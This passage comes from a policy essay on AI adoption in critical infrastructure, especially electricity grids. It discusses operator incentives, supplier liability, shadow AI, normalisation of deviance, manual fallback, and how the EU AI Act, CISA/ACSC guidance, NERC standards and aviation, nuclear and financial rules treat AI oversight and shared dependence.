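An agreement among the operators might not be enough either, because customers bear much of the damage from a blackout. If customers bore 80% of it, each task would cost the ten operators only $1 million in total, and they would agree to hand all five to AI. Somebody has to represent the customers, usually a regulator.

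The example ignores that many utilities charge regulated prices, so customers eventually receive part of the savings, which weakens the incentive to adopt AI. RAND still expects energy companies to come under "tremendous pressure" to cut costs with AI. The example also assumes that every task adds risk, but a tool that detects faults early might reduce it. If such a tool costs $2 million a year and prevents $5 million of expected damage, but the operator receives only $0.5 million of that benefit, the operator has no financial reason to buy it. Operators can therefore adopt too much AI that cuts costs and too little that makes the grid safer.

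In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) is more optimistic about incentives. Starting from Perrow's theory of normal accidents, Jackson argues that firms well prepared for recurring AI accidents could outperform those that won the early race. This seems right for preparation, since a utility whose staff can run its lines by hand reconnects its own customers sooner. It is less convincing for restraint, because an operator that hands fewer tasks to AI still loses power if its neighbours' choices bring down the grid.

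### Who answers for a mistake?

Responsibility for an AI tool is often unclear, which further weakens the incentive to be careful. One company may train the model, another may build the assistant, and a third may connect it to the utility's records. If the assistant approves an unsafe outage because a line limit was out of date, the assistant's supplier can blame the utility's records, and the utility can reply that the assistant should have caught the error. Thapa and colleagues list unclear responsibility between vendor and operator among the things that would slow the response to such a failure.

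Software contracts often cap the supplier's liability at about a year's fees. A supplier that charges $1 million a year would then pay at most 1% of a $100 million loss, so it has little financial reason to spend much on preventing one. The utility has more reason to prevent the loss, but it may lack the information to do so. *The AI Safety Paradox* (Coldicutt, Anyamele and colleagues, 2026), a review of 333 sources for Lloyd's Register Foundation, calls the opacity of AI supply chains a structural barrier to safety. It adds that explaining a system at the point of use cannot make up for missing information about how it was built.

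Most UK infrastructure organisations buy AI rather than build it, according to *AI Assurance in Critical National Infrastructure* by the technology trade association techUK. techUK therefore sees the purchase as a good moment to settle who owns the risk. That is sensible, but a small utility has little bargaining power over a supplier with thousands of customers. Standard contract terms for the whole sector would probably help more than each utility negotiating alone.

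Some AI tools enter a control room without anyone buying them. Shadow AI is the use of AI at work without approval or documentation, and Thapa and colleagues give troubleshooting, writing code and analysing incidents as examples. An engineer who pastes an alarm log into a public chatbot gets a quick answer, but the utility takes on most of the risk and has no record of the advice if something goes wrong. The utility may also depend on a model it never chose, and a survey of what operators have bought would miss that dependence.

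CISA and ASD's ACSC recommend logging access to AI services and tracking which data leaves the network. Logging won't catch an engineer who uses AI on a personal phone. A ban might push more people to do that, so a utility probably has a better chance of limiting shadow AI if it also provides an approved tool that is good enough that staff will use it.

### How warning signs become normal

The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied NASA's decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger and described what happened as the normalisation of deviance. On earlier flights, hot gas had damaged the rubber seals in the booster rockets. The designers had not expected this, but the shuttles came back safely, and engineers and managers gradually came to regard the damage as an acceptable risk. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), Vaughan argued that they had mostly followed their organisation's rules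 and that no single decision had looked reckless to them at the time.

A run of harmless warnings is weak evidence of safety. If each warning has a 5% chance of turning into an accident, ten in a row will end without an accident about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰). Suppose a grid assistant occasionally passes a request that it should have flagged, and an analyst catches the mistake each time. Staff may come to see these mistakes as a quirk that the analysts deal with, and stop reporting them. Managers who see few reports might then cut analyst jobs, although each mistake was evidence that the analysts were needed.

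An operator can guard against this by deciding before deployment how many missed requests a month would make it stop using the tool. CISA and ASD's ACSC recommend such thresholds for returning to non-AI systems. People can still find reasons to raise a threshold, but they have to do it openly.

Manual fallback tends to disappear for a similar reason. Suppose that drills and spare staff cost a utility $1 million a year and are needed on average once in 20 years. A manager who cuts them and leaves after three years has about an 86% chance of not needing them in that time, and each year's budget shows the saving. CISA and ASD's ACSC want every process that uses AI to be able to revert to conventional automation or manual control. Without staff who can take over, the utility may be unable to switch off the AI even if it believes the system is unsafe.

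### The cost of waiting

Delaying adoption also does harm, which can be just as hard to see. In the Swedish breast-screening trial, AI support led to 1.4 more detected cancers per 1,000 women. At that rate, a health service that screens 100,000 women a year would find about 140 fewer cancers in each year it waited. Earlier detection doesn't always save a life, but some of the women whose cancers were missed would probably have benefited from it.

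RAND modelled the grid during one bitterly cold week in Europe. Software that adjusts heating and cooling in commercial and industrial buildings more than doubled energy reserves and cut average costs by around 10%. A second kind, which moves demand to cheaper times of day, hardly changed prices but improved reserves and smoothed sharp swings in demand. Automatic control of wind turbines saved almost nothing.

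These results come from a model of one difficult week, so multiplying them by 52 would not give a reliable annual figure. Extra reserves are most valuable in such weeks, though. The benefits also came mainly from software in buildings, which is quite different from a language model advising a control room.

CSIS argues for using AI on transmission lines. Congestion, where cheap power cannot reach customers because the lines are full, costs the United States more than $20 billion a year. Operators traditionally give each line a fixed, cautious limit, although a line can carry more on a cool or windy day. AI weather forecasts let them adjust the limit to the conditions. Removing even 5% of congestion this way would save $1 billion a year. Adjusting the limit can also make the grid safer, because operators can lower it on hot, still days. On other days, they save money by giving up some of the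 safety margin.

CSIS also points out that a new power project typically takes about five years to go from requesting a grid connection to operating. AI can speed up the paperwork and engineering studies, and engineers have time to check the results before anything is built. The argument that delay is harmful is strongest for tools like these, which offer large benefits and have little direct control. It is much weaker as a reason to remove people from real-time decisions.

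### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act is the broadest binding law on the subject. It places the heaviest duties on high-risk systems. Under critical infrastructure, Annex III of the Act lists as high-risk any AI used as a safety component in managing road traffic, critical digital infrastructure, or supplies of water, gas, heating and electricity. The Act's introductory text describes a safety component as something that directly protects equipment or people but is not necessary for the system to function, such as a water-pressure monitor. An AI assistant that reviews outage requests could fall outside this description, even though its mistakes can overload a power line.

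Article 13 of the EU AI Act requires a high-risk system to be "sufficiently transparent to enable deployers to interpret a system's output". Deployers are the organisations that use the system. A supplier could plausibly meet this requirement with good instructions and accuracy figures, even if nobody understands the network. The Act also gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions that rely on high-risk AI, but this right doesn't cover AI used in critical infrastructure.

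Article 14 of the AI Act requires that a high-risk system can be "effectively overseen by natural persons". The organisation using the system must also make sure that its overseers have the necessary competence. This duty remains after this year's amendments, according to Mondaq's *The AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). The amendments softened the general duty to train staff, so employers no longer have to ensure that staff know enough about AI, but must take measures to support this. Sharma and Pursiainen propose going further than the Act's general wording by matching four modes of oversight to particular sectors, based on how complex the task is and how severe a failure would be.

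None of these high-risk duties applies yet. The Digital Omnibus, which amended the Act in July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety laws, such as medical devices and lifts. One reason was that the technical standards were late. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a regularly updated timeline, records that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published only one of the standards, on quality management. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) points out that the new dates are fixed whether or not the remaining standards arrive in time.

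The postponement also gives operators a reason to buy early. When the duties begin, high-risk systems already on the market or in use will fall under the Act only if their design later changes significantly. Regulators are to apply this rule by type and model, so later copies of an older product may also be exempt. Systems meant for public authorities must eventually comply regardless. If replacing the language model behind an assistant does not count as a significant change, a private utility could install an assistant in 2027 and be running a very different one by 2030 without ever coming under the high-risk rules.

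### Guidance for machinery and rules for the grid

In December 2025, CISA, ASD's ACSC and seven partner agencies published guidance that addresses the problems of a control room more directly. It is not binding, and its disclaimer states that "all actions taken under this document are voluntary". The agencies hold that "humans are responsible for functional safety" and want people involved in critical decisions. They also ask operators to explore interpretable models where possible.

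The most practical part of the guidance concerns suppliers. Operators should demand details of any AI in the products they buy, including where the models run, and should be able to switch AI features off. Suppliers should tell customers if they find signs that the AI can give improper advice. The guidance is voluntary, but a contract would make these terms binding on the supplier, and the terms would clear up some of the confusion over responsibility. The agencies acknowledge that current international AI standards are mostly about office IT.

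The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) already writes mandatory reliability standards for the high-voltage grid. They require organisations to staff real-time positions with certified operators who have "demonstrated minimum competency", and to have a plan for losing their main control centre. The standards generally specify results, such as keeping lines within their limits, whatever software an organisation uses, so it cannot excuse an overload by blaming its AI. But none of these requirements covers whether anyone can explain the software's advice, or whether neighbouring organisations use the same model.

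NERC did not write its cybersecurity standards with self-learning or frequently updated AI in mind, according to *AI in the Control Room*, a blog post by the training company HSI. NERC's white paper on AI in real-time operations, which the American Public Power Association summarises, is not binding.

NERC's strongest recent action on AI concerned AI's electricity use. In May 2026 it issued an alert at its highest level about data centres and other large computing loads. *NERC Warns AI Data Centers Threaten Grid Reliability* (Cuthrell, 2026) reports that more than 1,000 megawatts of such load had sometimes dropped off the grid within seconds, about as fast as a large generator fails. NERC (2026) gave grid organisations until 3 August to answer 30 questions about how they had carried out its recommended actions. NERC could use a similar questionnaire to ask which AI models these organisations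 use in their control rooms.

### Aviation, nuclear power and finance

Aviation regulators have strict, binding rules about failure but, so far, mostly guidance about AI. US design rules for airliners require a catastrophic failure to be "extremely improbable" and not to result from any single failure, whether or not the aircraft contains AI. The Federal Aviation Administration's 2024 roadmap for AI safety, which is not binding, distinguishes between AI that stays fixed after training and AI that continues to learn in service. The first kind is easier to fit into existing certification because the system in service is the same one that regulators approved.

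The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has gone further on explanation. In its 2024 guidance on machine learning, it asks for "understandable, reliable and relevant information" on how an application produces its results, with a level of detail and timing that suit the user. The attention to timing is welcome because a pilot may have only seconds to act. In late 2025, EASA began consulting on more formal specifications.

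Nuclear regulators in Canada, the UK and the US published a joint paper on AI in 2024 that sets out considerations for developers but no new requirements. Older rules are stricter. US regulations have long allowed only licensed operators to manipulate a reactor's controls. The design criteria for reactor protection systems also call for diversity in components and principles of operation "to the extent practical". This criterion directly addresses common-mode failure, but only within one plant. If every plant bought the same two different systems, each could satisfy the criterion while the industry depended on two suppliers.

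Financial regulators pay the most attention to shared suppliers. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates regulators from major economies, listed "service provider concentration" among the main AI-related vulnerabilities in a 2024 report. The Board cannot make binding rules, but the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act has been in force for banks and other financial firms since January 2025. It lets European supervisors designate a technology company as critical to the financial system and examine it directly, without having to rely on each bank's assessment.

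| Rules | Explanation | Human oversight | Shared dependence | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk duties | Users must be able to interpret the output | Required, by competent people | Not covered | Yes, from December 2027 for infrastructure |
| CISA and ASD's ACSC | Interpretable tools where possible | People involved in critical decisions | Operators ask about their own suppliers | No |
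| NERC standards | No specific duty | Certified operators | Physical grid, not AI models | Yes |
| Aviation | EASA guidance asks for it | Depends on the level of automation | Regulators can ground every aircraft of one type | Design rules yes, AI guidance no |
| Nuclear | No AI-specific duty | Licensed operators at the controls | Diversity within a plant | Design rules yes, AI paper no |
| Finance | Not the main concern | Not the main concern | Supervisors examine critical suppliers | EU law yes, Financial Stability Board no |

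### One operator at a time

Under most of these rules, each assessment covers one system at one operator. Ten utilities could each submit a flawless assessment of the same AI assistant, and no regulator would be required to check whether they all depended on one model.

A few measures cover more than one operator. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess systemic risks, meaning harms that can spread widely because so many others build on the model. The Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models since August 2026. For high-risk systems, the Act will require reports within two days of a serious disruption to critical infrastructure, which could help regulators spot a fault that several operators share. On the North American grid, reliability coordinators monitor power flows across a wide area and can give binding instructions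 to the operators within it, but nobody yet does the same for AI models.

In 2023, a US executive order required federal agencies to assess the risks of AI across the infrastructure sectors they oversee, but the next administration revoked it in January 2025. In the UK, RAND Europe is working with the AI Security Institute to develop a monitoring framework that also covers multiple sectors. It will supply indicators to policymakers and regulators but impose no duties.

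Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), a campaign group, proposes designating the AI industry as a critical infrastructure sector. It argues that existing frameworks do not adequately manage risks across the sector and that designation would improve coordination. This could help when one model fails at many utilities at once, because the government would already have a channel to the model's developer, but designation alone would not require a utility to have a backup.

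### Carnegie's proposals and the case against more rules

In a December 2026 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, Pendleton and colleagues recommend that federal and state governments, businesses and non-governmental bodies start applying established methods for managing risky technology to AI in infrastructure now. They argue that few safeguards exist for the most serious risks, and that changes will be difficult and prohibitively expensive once operators have built AI into their systems. They also expect AI to displace workers gradually, leaving fewer chances for people to step in or reverse course. They think investment in AI is now so large that the industry can afford to make it more resilient.

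The argument about timing is the strongest part, because a utility can write a shut-off switch into a contract before it signs, and can keep experienced operators more easily than it can replace them. The argument about money is weaker, because the investment is going to a handful of AI companies, while many of the costs of drills and backup systems would fall on utilities and their customers.

Critics object that rules written early are often wrong. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the AI Act requires too much of high-risk systems and that the Omnibus merely gave more time, with changes "more cosmetic than real". The missed deadlines support part of this criticism, since the EU wrote duties into law before anyone had agreed on the standards for meeting them, but they do not show that the duties are excessive.

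The SC Media opinion article *The government must designate AI as critical infrastructure sooner rather than later* supports designation, but not as a way to slow deployment, and prefers flexible risk thresholds to checklists that soon go out of date. Mercatus Center's *Critical Risks*, from early 2024, questions critical infrastructure as a basis for AI rules and calls for targeted regulation. The category is broad enough to include both a utility's billing chatbot and the controller that moves load between its power lines. The same rules would be too strict for the chatbot or too lax for the controller.

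Rules also risk discouraging useful tools. CSIS cites the US government's AI Action Plan, which attributes slow adoption partly to "a complex regulatory landscape", but also to distrust and a lack of clear standards. CSIS recommends standards for validating AI on the grid, because operators who can check a tool's reliability are more likely to buy it. Rules can therefore speed up adoption in some cases.

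In the example of the ten operators, a regulator could get the best result by charging $4.5 million a year for each task handed to AI. Each operator already bears $0.5 million of the risk per task, so the charge would bring its cost to the full $5 million, and every operator would hand over only three tasks. A real regulator cannot set this charge, because nobody knows how much each use of AI adds to the chance of a grid-wide failure. Limits on authority and compulsory drills don't require that number, although a regulator still has to judge whether they are worthwhile.

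Finding out which operators depend on which models would be cheaper than either. RAND wants regulators to require power companies to report any use of AI in the electric system. It also wants regulators to provide sandboxes where companies can test AI before connecting it to the grid. techUK also wants the government to map where infrastructure uses AI and who is responsible for it, but would add AI to existing incident reports instead of creating a new scheme. A duty to report every use would produce a long list with many minor tools, such as billing chatbots. Regulators could ask only about tools that control equipment or influence the next day's operations, and require each entry to name the underlying model.
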